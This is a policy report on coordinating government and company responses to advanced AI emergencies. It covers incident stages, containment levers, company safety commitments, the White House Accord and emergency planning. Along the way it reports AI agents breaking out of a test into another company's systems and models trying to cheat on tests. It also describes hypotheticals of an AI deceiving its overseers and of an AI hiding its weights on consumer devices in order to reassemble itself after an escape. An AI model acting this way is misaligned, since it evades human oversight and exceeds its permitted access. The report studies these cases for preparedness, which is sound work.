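# Coordinating Rapid Government and Company Responses to Risks from Advanced AI

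## What a rapid response is, and who could carry one out

A rapid response to a danger from advanced AI is action that companies or governments take within hours to months, faster than ordinary lawmaking, to prevent or limit serious harm. The danger comes from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others). Companies train these models using a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which AI models learn and later run. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, which limits what any response can achieve.

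In July 2026, a group of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, took about two days to get from exposed login credentials to administrator-level access at another company, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The parties who would have to respond work at very different speeds. A company can switch off a model within hours, while legislators take years. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act entered Congress that July, but Congress had passed no such law by October, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of who may halt a running AI system. Diplomacy has barely started. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by AI company employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI, which do not yet exist.

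In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a nation of geniuses. He grants that lawmakers are often slow for good reason, since governments have grave powers. His forecast assumes that present trends hold for another year or two, but even if they don't, AI is developing faster than Congress can respond.

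### Two kinds of response

Incident response means detecting, reporting, containing and recovering from a harmful AI event that has begun. In the July case, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the two companies had to find the agents, cut them off and repair the damage.

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

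Hugging Face could defend its own servers and OpenAI could stop its own tests without anyone else's agreement. A company that slows its research alone gets no such immediate relief and is at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts it, "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone." Pacing therefore requires ways to check that others are slowing too, some accommodation with competition law, and a plan for what happens if China does not join. An incident team needs logs, passwords and staff who are available immediately. Neither set of tools can replace the other, and Perez points out that the September proposals on pace leave open how anyone would stop a system already in operation. The two can still overlap, as when OpenAI responded to the July attack by delaying some of its frontier training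 runs, which also temporarily slowed development.

The incident that planners fear most is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably restrain or stop an AI system. There is no settled view of how severe the situation must be for the term to apply. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, includes any case where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The July attack nearly meets the broad definition but falls well short of the narrow one, so anyone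 who has promised to act on a loss of control will need to know which definition applies to their promise.

### The stages of an incident response

Security teams have a standard sequence for responding to computer break-ins, and Gruetzemacher adapts it to AI. The steps are roughly detection, notification, decision, containment and recovery. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that existing models of incident response do not address the particular risks of frontier AI, and proposes separate playbooks for developers, deployers and regulators. One difficulty is that the organisation that knows what is happening is often not the one with the authority to act.

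Detection depends mostly on the developer. Somani and colleagues found that it relies on the tests companies run before release and the monitoring they do afterwards, with little independent checking, and that a model may behave differently under test. Noticing a problem requires access to logs and to internal models that no customer has seen, both of which the company controls, but it doesn't require legal authority. A victim can detect and stop an attack without knowing where it came from, as Hugging Face did with the July intrusion.

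Someone then has to alert a person who can act. At one laboratory described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), staff report worrying model behaviour on an internal chat platform, colleagues decide how intensively to investigate, and alerts of moderate severity go to dedicated safety and security teams. The company largely decides whether to tell anyone outside it. Some US state laws require reporting or disclosure, but Perez finds that they give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments treat mandatory reports of critical incidents separately from protected sharing of near misses, presumably because a company that expects punishment for a near miss won't report it.

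Companies have fairly well-organised ways of deciding to act. The laboratory in the *Systems-Thinking* study has review committees, board oversight, and an executive-level safety officer responsible for decisions on scaling up its models. Arrangements outside the company are much weaker. No American law written for AI lets an official halt a system in operation, according to Perez, and the executive order on frontier AI of June 2026 does not specify who may order a stop. A year earlier, Somani and colleagues found a similar gap in companies' published safety frameworks, which set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

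Perez divides the decision into four questions: what it is technically possible to stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose reading of the evidence counts. Perez also had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 recorded incidents involving harmful AI systems. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained for analysis, nobody stopped the system. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, somebody could often have intervened but had no clear authority. With vehicles, robots and other systems that act on their own, the technical means were mostly missing. The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence of how a frontier emergency would go, because the incidents are largely everyday harms and the models' classifications of whether a stop "was possible" are subjective. The distinction between missing authority and missing technical means is more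 useful, because new legislation can supply only the authority.

Containment means restricting a model, its copies or its compute so that harm stops spreading. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures by how much they would disrupt everyone else. In the mildest class, the developer acts alone within a single data centre. The middle class involves shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. Only the operators can do this, and they would probably do it only if a government ordered them to. The most severe class means cutting power and industrial production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people and would need approval at the highest political level. As an incident grows, authority therefore passes from the developer to operators and governments, even though the developer still has most of the knowledge. This shift could be sudden, because Gruetzemacher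 expects few cases in which two or three data centres are the problem, since a system that has spread beyond one has probably spread much further.

Recovery can go wrong too. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting the restrictions before somebody has removed the threat puts everyone back where they were before containment. The developer again knows the most, and whoever ordered the stop has to agree to end it. Perez finds that current laws on stopping AI contain almost no terms for switching a system back on. Companies also have gaps. The laboratory in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* had not evaluated whether its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers did not intend.

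### The levers, and who controls them

| Lever | Who controls it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing access to a model | The developer, and cloud platforms that offer the model | Does not reach copies held elsewhere |
| Securing or isolating the weights | The developer and its data-centre operator | Too late once somebody has copied them |
| Cutting compute | Cloud providers and data-centre owners | They must know which machines to cut, and other customers may lose service |
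| Pausing a training run | The developer | Rivals continue, and outsiders cannot easily confirm the pause |
| Blocking a release | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | The model can still run inside the company |
| Hardening likely targets | Software makers, banks, utilities, governments | Slow, and never complete |

OpenAI used several of these measures after the July attack. It isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, stopped the evaluations and delayed training runs. The model was an internal research system that OpenAI never meant to release, so a power to block releases would not have applied to it.

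A company can withdraw access from some users or from everyone. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to real incidents, records that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT only in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority in 2023. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to shut foreign nationals out of two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

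Most of these measures fail against an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The developer can delete its own copy and take down the download page, but thousands of other copies may already be on private machines in many countries, running without any connection to the developer. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and no company monitors what they do with it. The same is true of stolen weights. Cloud providers can refuse to host a dangerous model, which helps if it needs a lot of compute. Otherwise, the remaining option is to make the targets harder to attack. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities behind the July attack soon. If that is right, withdrawing a closed model mainly gives defenders time to prepare.

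### The actors

AI laboratories have most of the knowledge and controls needed for a rapid response. Cloud providers can see who is renting large amounts of compute and can cut off their access, but they may know little about what a customer's model is doing. Microsoft, itself a large cloud provider, argues that developers cannot be solely responsible for safety because each company in the AI supply chain sees different risks and controls different safeguards.

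Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, test models and investigate incidents. Both examined the agents' behaviour in the July attack. Such evaluators know only what a company lets them see, and they cannot order the company to do anything.

Governments have set up specialist institutes of their own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements, which began with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and by May 2026 also covered Microsoft, Google and xAI. The UK AI Security Institute does similar testing, and reported in July 2026 that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat. These institutes probably understand the models better than anyone else in government, but other bodies hold the power to compel companies to act.

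Some of the authority to act lies with regulators who acquired it for other purposes, such as the US Commerce Department, through export controls, and Italy's privacy authority. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop function, and requires those who deploy them to suspend use when they see certain risks. But Perez finds that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence. Emergency agencies would step in once harm reached power supplies, hospitals or communications. They know how to manage a crisis and restore services, but they would depend on the AI laboratories to tell them what the system was doing.

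### Events of June to December 2026

- On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company took both offline for everyone, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains.
- OpenAI then delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest.
- In July about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
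- Later that month more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*.
- On 12 September the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within nine hours of its publication, a sequence set out by Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
- On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House Accord of voluntary safety commitments, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe, and whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."
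- In December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported.

### Five positions

People who agree that AI could cause serious harm still disagree about who should act and when. Some want companies to act first, by committing in advance to what they will do when a test reveals a specified dangerous capability. Somani and colleagues, among others, want governments to prepare as they do for other emergencies, with shared warning signs, reporting channels and regular exercises. Amodei and Microsoft are among those who want the power to block or restrict a dangerous model written into law before a crisis. Advocates of an international agreement to slow or halt frontier development believe that no company or country can safely hold back alone. Opponents of special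 emergency measures and coordinated slowing would rely on ordinary law and companies' self-policing. They warn that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up, as the former Trump official David Sacks did in Berkowitz's account.

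## The case for companies acting first, under commitments made in advance

The main reason to let companies act first is speed. They already have the test results, logs and controls, and can use them without waiting for a new law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that comprehensive legislation may be years away and that private companies hold critical information about frontier models. It therefore wants government to build on the safety frameworks companies have already written.

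This view assumes a response that takes between a few hours and several weeks. A company can withdraw a model in hours but may need weeks to build a missing safeguard. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A response on this timescale works only if the danger shows up in the company's own tests or logs early enough for a few weeks to make a difference.

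Amodei (2026) also thinks that a careful company can change how its rivals behave, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

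### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure once tests find a stated dangerous capability. Companies publish these promises in frontier safety frameworks. In its complete form, the commitment has four steps:

1. The company tests a model for a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. It compares the result with a threshold that it chose beforehand.
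3. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company must have a particular safeguard in place.
4. If the safeguard isn't ready, the company pauses training or release until it is.

Making commitments in advance lets a company decide what is too dangerous before it has a finished product to sell. Outsiders can also hold the company to those commitments.

These commitments are mostly about prevention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. It matches such policies to the first two phases of China's emergency system, prevention and monitoring, not to the later phases of rescue and recovery. An if-then commitment can therefore help a company decide whether to release a model, but it is much less useful once the company's agents are inside somebody else's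 servers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, includes a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

For a model past this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as its existing ones. These include classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous uses), exemptions from those filters only for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls. The policy also states that, with its protections in place, any developer should be able to argue strongly that neither its products nor its model weights, if stolen, make individuals or small teams significantly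 more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The other two steps are weaker. Anthropic does not name the test that would decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and says it cannot yet give such details in advance. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified beforehand because, it said, they could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This part of the policy also contains no promise to pause. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

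### Whether a company has to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. This commitment applied whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped it in a February 2026 update, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe as the policy's most significant so far.

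The current policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

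Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both of which depend on its rivals:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
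- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument for their own. It will then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race where some competitors are careless. Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for, and it is where a pause would have the greatest downsides. The company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that does not commit it to do so.

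Both promises also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, when AI systems build more capable successors and each round speeds up the next. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI has automated the research. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

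Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026. It decided that a model would not cross the second version of the test if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. The company argues that such a trend could well continue instead of accelerating. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed it, and the decision to delay would depend on who was right.

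OpenAI takes the opposite approach, setting requirements and reserving the right to relax them. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

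OpenAI's conditions are fairly demanding as written, and the public acknowledgement would at least alert everyone else. However, the condition about overall risk may be easier to meet than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, a second such model might add little to the total risk, and OpenAI itself would make that assessment.

Google DeepMind also publishes a framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. Semafor reports that DeepMind's chief executive, like Amodei, has suggested that no single company can slow development without regulatory input. All three companies have therefore expressed some doubt about holding back alone. Whether they could do so jointly is a bigger question, and it involves competition law.

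Anthropic's change of policy considerably damaged trust. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one contributor accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Another replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company to pause.

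The promises have some value, since Anthropic has to publish each new version and record the differences, which is how people learned that it had dropped the pledge. But nobody outside the company could stop the change. The commitment lasted only until the company expected it to become expensive, which is when it would have been most needed.

Legislators have started to give the frameworks some legal force. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York has passed a similar law, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice also commit to having a framework. These rules make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but the company still writes much of it. A law that requires the company to follow its framework therefore doesn't create a duty to pause unless the framework includes one.

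### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei made bringing in such evaluators the first step of his plan for slowing AI and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for its rivals.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the July attack. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

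OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay of a few weeks could matter a lot for a warning about a model that is already running. OpenAI can only request the delay, but an assessor that wants to keep its access may find it hard to refuse.

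The comparison with bank examiners is useful, but it overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only inspect, object and publish, and Anthropic decides what to do. This arrangement is still considerably better than the usual one, in which an evaluator tests a finished model from outside and may never learn about internal models. It should also make it harder for a company to hide a result that crosses one of its thresholds.

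### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of oversight that the accord calls for:

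1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
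4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

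The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. The standards are also internal, so the auditors may end up checking each company against rules it wrote itself. None of the accord's four layers links a particular test result to a particular response, so the accord is not an if-then commitment, though its auditors might notice if a company broke one.

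The accord carries no penalties. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Its signatories and backers disagree about its purpose. Basu recounts that Amodei described it to reporters as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Can outsiders make up for a company judging itself?

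A company that judges whether its own model has crossed a risk threshold has a large financial stake in the answer. CSET warned that competition may push companies to release models that cross their thresholds, since a rival might release something similar anyway. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. They also propose changes to the company's scaling policy, which the board approves.

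There is some evidence that commercial pressure distorts these decisions. Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment is one example. Another is a New York Times report, cited by Basu, that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In that case, the people with the best information were inside the company and gave the warnings, but the executives did not act on them.

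Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence to the contrary, since a company under commercial pressure chose to hold back a product. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. But one rise in the share price after a short delay is weak evidence of how investors would react if a company fell a year behind. The pause also applied to general release, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Delaying a public release does not by itself reduce the near-term danger of sabotage by misaligned models, which Anthropic's own policy places mostly within the major AI companies because they use such models heavily.

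Defenders of the company-first approach reply that evaluators and auditors now supply the missing check, and they are partly right. Embedded evaluators can see internal evidence and disclose it publicly, which makes outright concealment much riskier. Anthropic also plans to have outside reviewers comment publicly on its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reviewing organisations must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their reputation and revenue should not depend entirely on working with AI developers.

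The rules for when this review must happen are less reassuring. Anthropic has to get one only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The company itself decides whether its model is highly capable, and if it wrongly concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold, no review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can partly remedy this because it can ask for a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewers.

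The review is also far too slow for an emergency. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, which is soon enough to influence a decision about next year's models but not the response to an incident that unfolds over two days. The separate yearly check on whether Anthropic followed its policy covers only procedure, not whether the decisions were good. Of the outsiders discussed here, only embedded evaluators could plausibly keep up with an emergency, and they would still need to persuade the company to act.

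The outside checks solve much of the problem of secrecy but much less of the problem of authority. Companies should probably act in the first hours of an incident, because nobody else can. They have also shown that they will accept a delay of a few weeks. There is much less reason to expect them to hold back for many months while a careless rival overtakes them, and Anthropic openly declines to promise this in its policy.

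Anthropic does not treat its own policy as sufficient. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In his November essay, Amodei goes further and proposes legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development.

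## The case for preparing as governments prepare for other emergencies

Companies would have to act in the first hours of an AI emergency, largely because no government is ready to. Supporters of emergency preparedness want governments to plan for AI emergencies as they already plan for pandemics, terrorist attacks and wars, by deciding in advance who will be in charge, what those people will need to know and what they will be able to do.

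Advocates of this preparation argue that prevention will sometimes fail. A test can miss a dangerous capability, a company can misjudge a result, and criminals can misuse a model that its developer released carefully. Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of a world that relies on AI agents.

Once an incident has begun, it is probably too late to write a plan. The July attack took two days, which would not be long enough to settle which agency is in charge, find people who understand the model and work out which machines to disconnect. Governments have often left such work until the crisis itself. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that officials built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware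 attack and the COVID-19 pandemic.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a threat is worth preparing for if it is plausible, even when experts disagree about how likely it is. Leaders also rarely choose which crises they face. Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset the plans of an American president.

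Supporters generally assume that a serious incident could happen within one to three years and would require a response within hours or days. But many industry insiders told Axios in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to twelve months (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). This is only an informed guess, but it affects what governments should do first, because some of the proposed measures would take longer than that to build.

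### What governments would build

The main American proposals differ over what the government lacks most. Wasil and colleagues emphasise the need for people who would hear about an emergency in time and recognise it. Somani and colleagues want a shared understanding of what counts as a loss of control. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger agency. Gruetzemacher focuses on what anyone could do after an AI system has escaped control.

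Wasil and colleagues described three hypothetical emergencies and asked how the federal government would detect and handle each one. In the first, an AI system escapes its developer's control. In the second, a foreign power steals a model's weights. In the third, users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

In the loss-of-control story, a company has an AI system that speeds up its research roughly tenfold. Tests suggest that the system can almost reliably deceive the scientists overseeing it, and the evaluators doubt they could tell if it were lying. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom to contact in government or whether anyone would take them seriously.

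The recommendations follow fairly directly from this story. Officials would regularly interview employees of frontier companies, and staff trained to recognise an AI emergency would answer a hotline. Government inspectors would work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants. A new emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. The government would also hold regular drills and agree on what would trigger each plan.

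These inspectors would work for the government and have an emergency unit to alert, unlike the embedded evaluators that companies have since brought in.

Inspectors would still need to know what to look for, and Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition and criteria for loss of control, and companies to rehearse how they would escalate an alarm. Speed matters because containment may not work if the AI has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices.

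The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has since proposed seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. A common list would help inspectors and companies discuss the same evidence. But a model that is good at deceiving people is hard to catch, so these signs may appear last.

The Federation of American Scientists proposal focuses on funding and access to the president. It would expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, raising its annual budget from $10 million in mid-2025 to $67–155 million, and spend another $155–275 million on setup. The center's director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency sessions of the National Security Council, which coordinates American security policy.

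The enlarged centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff and its own computing facility, secure enough to withstand attacks by hostile states. The facility could be fairly small. The proposal cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models, compared with the 16,000 used to train one large model in 2024. Security is more difficult because some tests require the government to hold a copy of the model's weights, which gives thieves another place to steal them from.

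Construction of the secure facility would begin only 12 to 18 months into the programme. If the industry insiders are right about timing, a government starting now would face its first major incident before the facility was built. The work planned for the first six months would therefore matter most. In that time, the government would agree with companies on emergency access to their models and borrow secure computers from the Department of Energy.

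The proposal leaves new legal powers for later study, a common gap in American planning. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the government's AI Action Plan left questions about authority and implementation open. China, by contrast, issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025 (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025).

### When people can and cannot regain control

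Gruetzemacher divides losses of control into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. A response plan can help only with the first kind, so any useful work on the second has to happen before control is lost.

That work consists mostly of making the world harder for a hostile AI to take over. For example, robots and other autonomous machines could require cryptographic authorisation built into their hardware, and people could keep physical controls for rapidly shutting down energy systems. These barriers are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a much more intelligent system couldn't get around. With enough of them, people might be able to recover, though at great expense, from a situation that would otherwise have been impossible to recover from.

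Gruetzemacher then separates the recoverable cases by cause. In an accidental loss of control, no system is trying to defeat its operators. Many AI agents might interact too quickly for people to supervise, as trading programs can when they cause a sudden market crash. The right response is a circuit-breaker, which cuts the connections automatically and allows a quick restart. Stock exchanges halt trading during steep falls, power grids disconnect when their frequency becomes abnormal, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. If the circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

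In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally resists. People would then respond with increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. That could be very hard to verify. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news for signs that the restrictions are easing and then reassembles the model.

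The best chance of stopping a capable AI would come shortly after it escapes, when it still depends on computers that people can identify and hasn't yet made backup copies elsewhere. If such a window exists, governments have a strong reason to prepare, because a government that spends those hours working out who is in charge will probably miss it.

Responders may find it difficult to tell the two kinds of incident apart quickly enough, and a team that mistakes an adversary for an accident might restart everything too soon. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that cases can overlap. The July attack had features of both kinds, since OpenAI had not intended it but the agents broke in deliberately.

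Circuit-breakers also need a measurable trigger. Exchanges, grids and reactors have agreed limits on prices, frequencies and temperatures, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for a large group of AI agents. Gruetzemacher is probably right that automatic cut-offs inside a single data centre would be cheap to install now. The designers of a national cut-off would need a much better idea of what should trigger it, since a false alarm could shut down services across the country.

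Preparation could also make leaders more willing to act. A president who expects a power cut to kill hospital patients will hesitate to order one, even to stop a dangerous AI. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends strengthening backup power and supplies of food and medicine, and argues that this is politically easier than slowing AI development. These measures would also help in other disasters, which means much of the money would be well spent even if no AI ever escaped.

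Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, wrote a playbook for responding to loss of control of AI that Gruetzemacher considers thorough and more specific than earlier plans.

### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

These plans start from threats their authors selected, and a government that selects the wrong ones may prepare for something that never happens. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this problem. They observe that governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the highest-ranked. Such a ranking is unreliable for AI because expert estimates of timing differ by orders of magnitude. Britain's national security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or seem less likely than once in 100,000 years.

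Capability-based planning means working out what a government would need to be able to do across many possible crises, without first deciding which is most likely. Defence and homeland security planners have used it for decades. Mengesha and colleagues adapted it to AI and tried it in a small pilot.

The team began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, AI-enabled biological threats, AI-enabled cyber threats, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each kind, they chose three axes with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations. The axes for loss of control are whether the AI is concentrated or widely spread, whether the harm is tangible or intangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place. The team looked for a scenario to fit each combination, and the resulting library has 28 scenarios.

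This procedure makes it harder for planners to fill the list with whatever currently worries them. Of the 15 national planning scenarios the US government drew up in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism. The choice of axes can still introduce bias, but other people can at least see it and object.

The team then defined each capability as a function applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "deployment" means the government can cut off a model already in use. The full list has 65 of these pairs.

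For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates:

1. Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
3. Would the response fail without it because no realistic substitute exists?

If the answer to the first question is no, the rater leaves the rest blank. Otherwise the rater also scores effectiveness and side effects from one to three. Effectiveness ranges from a negligible difference to a change in the course of the crisis. Side effects range from money and effort alone to severe harm that may last for years.

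The scores aren't added together. A government instead chooses a rule that reflects its priorities, and counts the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfies the rule. The pilot compared five rules:

| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is needed, helps at least partly, and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
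| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Institutional mobilisation (bringing the relevant public bodies into action) and joint action with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start preparing before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

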